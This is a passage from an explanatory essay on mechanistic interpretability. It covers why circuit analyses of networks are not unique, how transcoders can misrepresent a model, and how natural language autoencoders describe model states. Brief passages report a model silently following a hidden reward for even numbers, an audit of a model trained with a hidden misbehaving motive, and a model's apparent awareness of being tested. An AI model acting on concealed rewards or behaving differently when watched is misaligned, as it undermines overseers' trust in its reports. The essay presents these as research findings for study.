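The network needs both pieces of information to compute XOR, so one unit has to be "not both" and the other "neither". This circuit has 24 sets of labels. In twelve, the first unit is "not both" and the second is "neither", and in the other twelve these two labels are swapped.

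Both versions are probably wrong. Both units seem to register how many inputs are true, and the conflict arises because the researchers allowed only two values per unit. A label with three values would remove the conflict. But it wouldn't show which circuit this second network uses, because the network has 59 circuits that compute XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from an algorithm. They tested the two ways of building XOR described above on their main network, and both scored 100% on interchange interventions. Together, the algorithms had 159 minimal mappings with perfect scores. So altering internal states doesn't single out one account either, even without the elaborate maps that Sutter and colleagues used to align almost any algorithm with a network.

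Some of these rivals differ only in notation. For the second network, the researchers tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length, and four had perfect mappings. One was "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another was "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". By a law of logic, these are the same formula with some values reversed. Under one formula, a unit stores "A and B", and under the other, the same unit stores "not both", depending on whether we call a high activation true or false.

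Other differences matter more. For the first of these formulas, one perfect mapping places "A or B" in the first unit of a layer and another places it in the third. Someone who wanted to disable that step would have to know which unit to change.

### More inputs and larger networks

Testing circuits on more inputs may not single one out. Researchers tried this in 2026 with XOR networks that had only two units in each hidden layer. They compared the raw numbers that the network and its circuits produced, not just the true-or-false answers. They also added noise to the inputs and used values far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1. When they had trained the network on noisy inputs, these tests couldn't separate the two best circuits. When they had trained it without noise, one circuit did better with noise and another with the large values. Under some kinds of noise, a circuit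 computed XOR more reliably than the whole network. An account of the network should also predict its mistakes, so this counts against the circuit as an account, though it would be an advantage in a replacement.

Larger networks also have more rival accounts. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping from an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. They also found several accounts of networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate, so the rivals don't depend on training.

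But the number of accounts fell as the researchers trained a network to compute more gates at once, from one to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more things, so we can't tell from the XOR results how many accounts of a language model will pass the tests. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can extract many and compare them.

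### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers ran the task with words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each combination of model and input type, 75 in total.

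They used ACDC, the automatic method that did well on networks with known algorithms. It goes through the model's connections one at a time and replaces the value each one carries with the value it would carry on a scrambled prompt. If the model's output hardly changes, ACDC deletes the connection.

In the largest model, two circuits found with words from different frequency bands shared, on average, only 37% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. Two circuits found with words from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference comes from the instability of the search rather than from the model copying rare and common words in different ways.

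Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining difference mattered. They started with the connections shared by the circuits for every type of input and added those that ACDC had selected for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the other types of input. So connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected for at least three of the five types of input were enough to achieve nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy.

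They also swapped internal states between prompts with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts used the same band made almost no difference. To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Circuits for the two cues overlapped much less than repeated circuits for one cue, and connections specific to one cue didn't help with the other.

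There is strong evidence that one mechanism copies both rare and common words, but the claim that the circuits are interchangeable needs some qualification. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. When they repeated the study with a grammatical task, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

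The study also shows that a lenient test can easily hide such differences. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those the search deleted. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all types of input by 85 percentage points.

### Thousands of ways to run the search

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices instead of the words. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who studied the same model would write the same thing. The model was GPT-2 small, and its task was to work out who received something, as in the example of Juana and Kristi.

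An analyst has to decide how to rank connections, what to replace a deleted one with, how to score a circuit and how much error to allow. Mahale took several published options for each decision and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement, which fit 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, which fit 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers.

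Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time on the same comparison, so the searches do better than chance. But 27% is a lot for a question as basic as whether the computation happens early or late in the model.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right, using Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

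κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The circuits agreed on 60% of the examples, but kappa was only 0.015, because circuits with these success rates would agree about that often even if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale concluded that the circuits weren't different versions of one mechanism, and presented this as a reply to Makou and colleagues.

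### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies compared very different collections of circuits. Makou and colleagues used one method with fixed settings for each model, and all their copying circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except those from the smallest model. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, out of a possible 32,491. A third had only 10, and these were right only about half the time. Two circuits that can barely do a task have little reason to succeed on the same examples, whatever the model does. These small circuits show that analysts can get very different results with published settings, but they are weak evidence about whether the model has more than one mechanism.

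Kappa stayed close to zero even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. But a low kappa means less when mistakes are rare. If two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on more than 90% of examples and still have a kappa of zero. A circuit's mistakes also depend on which parts the search removed, so two circuits could share the same main mechanism but fail on different examples because they lack different minor parts.

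Mahale's correction weakens one part of the case made by Makou and colleagues, who reported that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. These circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own type of input. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples, so the reported agreement is close to what chance would produce. The evidence from moving connections between circuits and swapping states doesn't have this problem, and the swaps don't depend on ACDC.

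Both sets of results can therefore be right. A model may use the same mechanism for rare and common words even though analysts using different settings describe it in contradictory ways. Researchers could test this directly by running the transfer tests on circuits that were found with different settings and that perform the task well. Mahale has registered plans to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, one of the models that Makou and colleagues used.

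### Changing Scar to Simba

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked at much smaller parts of language models. In a popular kind of demonstration, researchers change a few neurons (units in a model's MLPs) and show that the model's answer changes too. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar), a model may first have to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected twelve neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model was asked who the main character was. The model's preferred answer changed to Simba.

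Yavuz tried this with questions of the same form in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It worked for 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question, and twelve random neurons never had this effect. Because twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone.

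This doesn't necessarily mean there are two rival accounts. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the twelve neurons reduces the model's preference for Scar by 1, and the preference is 3.5. Any four neurons will then change the answer, which gives 495 smallest subsets. But a single account covers them all: each neuron contributes 1, and the answer changes when the total exceeds 3.5. The accounts compete only if we insist on naming one smallest subset as the cause. This also fits a pattern Yavuz noticed after seeing the data, that separate subsets were common when the model's preference for its answer was weak and less common when it was strong.

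Another experiment shows that neurons can pass several tests without storing the facts they appear to store. Yavuz picked twelve neurons that affected a small model's answers to questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held for new questions. This does not show that the neurons store facts about capitals. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so replacing them with activations from a question about a different capital changed almost nothing. The model seems to depend on a steady signal from these neurons.

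### Accepting several accounts

One response, from Méloux and colleagues, is that we may not need a single account if we want explanations mainly for prediction and control. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. The two formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

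The comparison fits the two XOR formulas that differ only in notation, but it fits Mahale's circuits badly, because an engineer who wants to change a behaviour will start in a different place depending on whether the early or late layers are responsible. Accepting several accounts does little harm if they agree about everything we plan to do with the network. But researchers usually know only that the accounts agree on the tests they have run, and an engineer may want to make a change that nobody has tested.

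Davidson dealt with rival theories by treating only what they have in common as real. Makou and colleagues similarly advise researchers to run a circuit search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. This works for the copying task, where those connections produce nearly all of the behaviour. It would leave very little of Mahale's circuits, since the median pair had only 4% of their connections in common.

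### Counting equivalent accounts as one

Another response is that many of the rival accounts are the same account at a higher level. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two accounts are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They offer this definition partly as an answer to Méloux and colleagues. They think that if many circuits can fit one account and many accounts can fit one circuit, we should compare whole families of circuits instead of individual ones.

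The definition should treat the two XOR formulas that differ only in notation as equivalent, because a network that stores "A and B" also stores "not both" if we reverse the labels. It should treat the other two algorithms as different, because a network could have one unit for "A without B" and another for "B without A", but no unit for "A or B" before the final answer. The definition would therefore reduce the number of rival accounts of an XOR network, but not to one.

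Sun and Toneva also devised a way to estimate whether two models use the same algorithm when nobody knows what the algorithm is:

1. Alter parts of the first model that don't affect the task, to make a variant that should use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert the variant's internal states into those of the first model, and into those of the second.
3. Record which model the variant is closer to.
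4. Repeat this with many variants of both models.

If the models use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to the other model about as often as to its own original, and the score approaches 1. If variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and made a hundred transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task of working out who received something, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Earlier researchers had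 found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

A weakness of the method is that making variants requires knowing which parts of a model don't affect the task. Sun and Toneva took this from circuits that other researchers had published. If different settings produce different circuits, they will also produce different variants, and perhaps different scores. The definition also depends on how much detail we include. An account that specifies only a network's outputs fits every network that produces them, so at that level all extensionally equivalent networks count as the same.

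### Treating an account as an estimate

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to their emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks often make similar mistakes. In its demonstration, a probe could partly predict whether film reviews were positive by using the internal states of a language model with random weights.

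The paper proposes that researchers treat an account of a network as a statistical estimate. They should specify in advance which questions the account has to answer, what kinds of account they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an account e is then

L(e) = average over the questions of the distance between the network's answer and e's answer

and the best account is the one with the lowest error. If several are tied, the task isn't identifiable, and researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

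Whether the tests single out one account therefore depends on which questions we ask. For the network that adds x, y and z, the x + y and y + z accounts do equally well if we ask only about ordinary inputs, but not if we also ask about swaps. If two accounts are right on every question, they are also right on any subset, so asking fewer questions can't separate them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several accounts may do equally well on the tests. The first is that many formulas may fit the same data, as many curves pass through the same few points. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of account, for example by limiting their complexity. The second is that the network may contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour, in which case we need more precise interventions to find out what each pathway does. If two pathways really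 do the same job, an account that mentions only one is incomplete, so a test should not force us to choose between them.

The paper also recommends testing whether an account does better on the trained network than on networks with random weights. If it scores higher on the trained network than on each of 20 random ones, the probability of this by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The test would expose the non-linear maps that fitted untrained language models almost perfectly. It wouldn't help us choose between accounts that all beat chance, and the paper calls it a low bar.

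Mahale's study includes a rule for deciding when conflicting accounts are good enough to use. Analysts list the settings they could defend, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share of the results support it. If we tolerate 20% disagreement, the most common statement needs the support of 80% of the circuits, but in Mahale's main comparison it had 41%. Even the vaguest kind of statement tested, which had only two possible versions, reached 73%.

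## Substitute models and translations that reproduce a network's states

When a network's own units are hard to interpret, researchers often train a substitute whose parts are easier to read and explain the network by explaining the substitute. A substitute that matched only the network's final answers could work in a different way, as the table of stored sums does, so researchers usually train it to reproduce the network's internal values too, often at every layer. Comparing internal values would be enough to distinguish the loop program from the formula, which has no running totals. It is harder to distinguish neural networks this way, because a single layer can do a lot of computation between one internal value and the next.

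### How researchers train a transcoder

A *transcoder* is a substitute for one of a transformer's MLPs, which are hard to read because each unit often seems to respond to several concepts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For an input x, the transcoder computes

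z = ReLU(Wx + b)

output = Vz + d

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The list z contains the activations of the transcoder's units. W and b determine how strongly an input activates each unit, and V determines what each active unit adds to the output. Training adjusts these numbers to minimize

(MLP's output − transcoder's output)² + c × (sum of the activations in z)

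The first term penalizes errors. The second pushes most activations to zero, and a larger c gives fewer active units but bigger errors.

Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random units from one transcoder and found a recognizable pattern in what activated 41 of them. One unit in a transcoder for GPT-2 small responded to the endings of mostly Polish surnames, such as "owsky" and "zyk". Transcoders also make it easier to trace connections between layers. A unit's direct influence on a unit in a later transcoder is the earlier unit's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which researchers can calculate from the weights without running the model.

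Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term of the training objective the "faithfulness loss". It measures behavioural faithfulness to one MLP instead of the whole model. A transcoder that scores perfectly on it matches that layer's input-output behaviour, but may or may not compute the outputs the way the MLP does.

Transcoders have to match the model after every layer, which limits how far their algorithm can differ from the model's. Chris Olah of Anthropic compares this to sorting in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025). Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that had to have the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Olah then constructed a case in which a transcoder's algorithm differs from the model's anyway.

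### The unit that memorized an input

The target network in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each number in the training inputs was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on these inputs recovered the target's units almost exactly.

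Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra unit, which adds

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

to the output. Training sets λ and b. If they are 1 and 2, for example, the unit's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it returns p, which is the right answer. The transcoder's ordinary units for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stayed off when the input was p. The target has no such extra unit and treats p like any other input, so someone who read the transcoder as an account of the target would wrongly conclude that the target had memorized p.

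This happens only if the training data repeats an input and the training penalizes active units. Three ordinary units have to be active to handle p, but the memorizing unit can handle it alone, so the penalty favours memorizing. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the amount of memorization depended on their product.

Both conditions are common, since text from the internet repeats many passages and transcoders are meant to have few active units. But language models also memorize repeated passages, and when they do, a transcoder unit that memorizes the same passage is correct. We can't tell from the unit alone whether the language model memorized the passage too.

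In Olah's case, we can find the error by testing inputs close to p. For (0.9, 1, 1), followed by zeros, the target returns the input unchanged. If the transcoder's ordinary units stay off, its memorizing unit has an activation of 2.9 − 2 = 0.9, and the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). So the two networks compute different functions, although they agree on the transcoder's training data, which contained p many times and almost nothing close to it.

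### Matching derivatives

Olah's remedy is to compare derivatives as well as outputs. The derivatives of a layer form a table, called the *Jacobian*, which shows how fast each output changes when each input changes. Near p, each of the target's outputs depends only on its own input. The memorizing unit makes each of the first three outputs depend on all three inputs, so the two Jacobians are clearly different even at p, where the outputs match. Olah added a penalty for this difference:

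(target's Jacobian − transcoder's Jacobian)², summed over all entries

Calculating every entry of both Jacobians would take far too much computation for a large model. Researchers can instead multiply each Jacobian by the same random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes little computation and gives the same answer on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy case, the penalty removed the memorizing unit, but the units for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

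Olah presents this as a promising direction but points out two problems. A transcoder can improve its match artificially by developing barely active units with large weights, which change its derivatives a lot but add little to the penalty on activations. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Suppose the model spreads one concept over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the concept is active, the Jacobian will contain one large effect for the concept and nine small ones that are only side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be harder to read and no more informative.

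The remedy, comparing derivatives, is still a test of input-output behaviour, because two layers that agreed on every possible input would also have the same derivatives. It helps because researchers can train a transcoder on only a limited number of inputs, and each derivative provides information about nearby inputs. It works in Olah's case because the transcoder gives wrong answers right next to p.

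### Two steps turned into one

A concept often persists through several layers of a model, so separate transcoders for each layer will contain copies of the same unit. A *cross-layer transcoder* avoids this by letting each unit contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers at Anthropic used one to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows that this design can hide steps the model takes.

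The researchers built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 for true or −1 for false, and it should return true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one unit, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

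The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers exactly for all sixteen possible inputs, but none of its second-layer units was ever active. Eight of its first-layer units worked like a look-up table. Four of these each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered the two steps.

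An interchange intervention would expose the mistake. When a = b = c = 1 and d = −1, g is 1 and e, f and h are 0, so i is 0. If we replace e with 1, its value when b is −1, the network's second layer computes 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 and the answer changes to true. The cross-layer transcoder computes the final answer directly from a, b, c and d, so it predicts no change.

Matching a network's states at every layer, like matching its outputs, is therefore not enough to explain it. Every internal value was right for every input, but the account of what caused the final value was still wrong. Olah's comparison with sorting assumes that each step works from the results of the step before, but a cross-layer transcoder can skip those results and start again from the input.

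The penalty on active units encourages such shortcuts, because once a first-layer unit is active, having it contribute to a second layer adds very little to the penalty. In common versions of the training, the penalty depends on the combined length of all the unit's output weights. Two sets of output weights of length 1 have a combined length of √2, about 1.41, whereas two separate units would add up to 2. The researchers suggested penalizing each set separately, but someone who tried this with Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active units were distributed across the layers.

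One reader of an early published version of this work asked the researchers to show that the transcoder and the network give different outputs for inputs other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful account mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the researchers thought the test was worth running but disagreed with this criterion, because two systems can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods.

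The researcher is right about that, but new inputs are not the reader's only practical concern, because people who study a network's mechanism usually want to change it. The cross-layer transcoder would mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect of disabling the second layer, even on the sixteen inputs.

The evidence that this happens in language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later layers, while ordinary transcoders did not. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 completes a phrase from a software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When they used ordinary transcoders, they found general mechanisms for lists of present-tense verbs, plus some memorized corrections. When they used a cross-layer transcoder, the model seemed only to have memorized the phrase.

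Two units from the ordinary transcoders also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and to none of 20 others. Weakening these units made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". This is good evidence that the model has such a mechanism, but the researchers accept that they don't know the true circuit, so the cross-layer transcoder could still accurately represent how the model completes this phrase.

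Researchers can reduce their dependence on a substitute by testing its predictions on the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a cross-layer transcoder indicated that the model first represented Texas. Researchers replaced that representation with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, regard such tests as the best available standard, because a substitute that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They add that the tests don't completely remove the dependence on the substitute, since the altered features still come from the transcoder.

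### Putting internal states into words

Units in a transcoder still need labels, and someone has to work out what each one responds to. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, skip this step by training one language model to describe another model's internal states in English. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two models, both made from copies of the model that researchers want to explain:

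1. The verbalizer receives the target model's state at one word piece, after one particular layer, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the original state, and produces a list of numbers.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this list is close to the original state, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

As in radical interpretation, the researchers have no dictionary to check the results against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that since nobody knows what a state encodes, the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They measure accuracy as the *fraction of variance explained*:

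1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which raised the score to 0.3 or 0.4, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. This training made the descriptions readable, so their readability is not evidence that they are true.

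### What an accurate reconstruction shows

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a state, not that it is right about what the state does. Suppose the verbalizer output "This text mentions a penguin" whenever the target model was processing text about Korean history, and never otherwise. The reconstructor would learn to produce the state for Korean history from that sentence. The reconstruction could be perfect even though every description would be false.

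Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their verbalizers had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on what the words mean rather than on unusual wording. But it doesn't rule out consistent falsehoods, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

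A better test is to check the descriptions against the text the target model was reading. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 produced many false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. General statements about a text's theme were more often right than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several word pieces were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false statements.

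According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training. However, Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), and their combined index of unsupported statements and writing defects rose as the reconstructions improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

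Lek and colleagues also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the statements in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. However, a separate language model that saw only the descriptions classified the texts, for example by topic or tense, with about 80% to 85% accuracy.

One of their examples shows how a description can be both useful and false. The text gives the real name of a singer who uses the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicates that the text is about someone's real name, but the three names it gives are all wrong. It would still help a reader who wants to know what kind of text the model is processing.

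These figures need some care because Lek and colleagues compared descriptions with the text, not with the model's internal processing. A verbalizer could correctly report a word that the model was planning to write and still have the statement counted as unsupported. A statement that fits the text may also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge or guesswork. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore recommends judging separately whether each statement is true of the state and whether it is based on the state.

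Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine a state that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's guess. Their method rewards such information by having the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred copy of the state. If the blurred copy could be either up or right, knowing that the state is horizontal shows that it is right. The method kept most of the descriptions' usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported statements, though it can still reward false ones.

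### Changing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into states. They then added the difference between the two states to the model's own state. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it used "mouse" or "house" instead.

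This doesn't prove that the original description was right. Adding a direction that represents mice might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". A test closer to an interchange intervention replaces the whole state with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found the plan.

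In a second experiment, the change in behaviour was less directly connected to the words the researchers edited. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers more often. They conclude that the description captures the model's belief about the reward.

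Šekrst and Geld think the result supports a weaker conclusion. The added difference may have worked like a new instruction. If so, the result shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief. The state could instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. Their reading fits the evidence at least as well as the belief reading does. The experiment is also fragile, since the researchers report that it doesn't seem to work through the public version of the model.

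The strongest support for the descriptions comes from cases where researchers could check them by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its states mentioned Russian long before it replied. This led the researchers to suspect a particular fault in its training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. In another test, auditors had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools.

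These successes show that the descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but they give us less reason to trust a description that we can't check. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 26% of the problems in one set of coding tests, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making the tests more realistic tended to lower such figures. Something in the model's state clearly distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looked would produce the same pattern.

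### Studying the neurons themselves

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers may not need substitutes. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped establish the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. That idea led many researchers to adopt substitutes, but he now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

According to Cammarata, a neuron's different jobs are usually related, because each grows out of an earlier one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. In Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He presents these as rough figures that depend on what counts as one job.

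If he is right, there is no risk that a substitute contains parts the network lacks, because neurons are parts of the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives his proposal some support, reporting that many transcoder units are "neurons in disguise". In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, a selection of the MLPs' own neurons matched the derivatives of the original MLPs better than transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment.

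Researchers still have to describe what each neuron does, and a description can be wrong even if the neuron is real. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Using a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

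Predicting when a neuron is active may not reveal what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. They also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

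A larger difficulty is the number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each word piece to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

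Nobody could follow 286,000 neurons at once, even with an accurate description of each, so researchers would have to group or summarize them. Yavuz found that separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change an answer, so it may not be obvious which grouping to use. A summary could also reproduce the neurons' combined effect but misdescribe how they produce it, as the cross-layer transcoder did with only five neurons.

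## Choosing between accounts that pass the tests

Several accounts of a network can reproduce its behaviour and predict what happens when researchers change its internal states. Researchers then need another way to choose between them. Some prefer the simplest account, and others prefer the one most useful for their task.

### Measuring simplicity by length

A common measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits (zeros and ones) it takes to write an account down. Take the program that looks up stored sums, cut it down to its first 100 entries, and suppose that three of them are corrupt. We want to record what this program returns, errors included. The largest correct sum is 5,050, which fits in 13 bits, so copying out the table takes

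100 × 13 = 1,300 bits

Alternatively, we can write down the rule n(n + 1)/2 and list the exceptions. At 8 bits per character, the rule takes 64 bits. We need 7 bits to state how many exceptions there are, and for each exception another 7 bits to identify the entry and 13 to give its value. The total is

64 + 7 + 3 × (7 + 13) = 131 bits

The rule with its exceptions stays shorter than the table until 62 of the 100 entries are exceptions. Its advantage grows with the size of the table. For 1,000 entries, the table takes 19,000 bits, and the rule itself still takes 64. Dennett used the same kind of comparison to decide whether a pattern is real.

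A short rule that fits is very unlikely to be a fluke. There are 2¹³⁰⁰ possible tables of this size but at most 2⁶⁴ rules of 64 bits, so almost no table has a rule this short. If we find one, we can be confident that the outputs follow a pattern, but not that the program uses the rule. This program doesn't, because it only looks up its answers.

A short description doesn't always help us understand something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanations as a kind of compression, but they point out that a zip file doesn't obviously give us more understanding than the original file.

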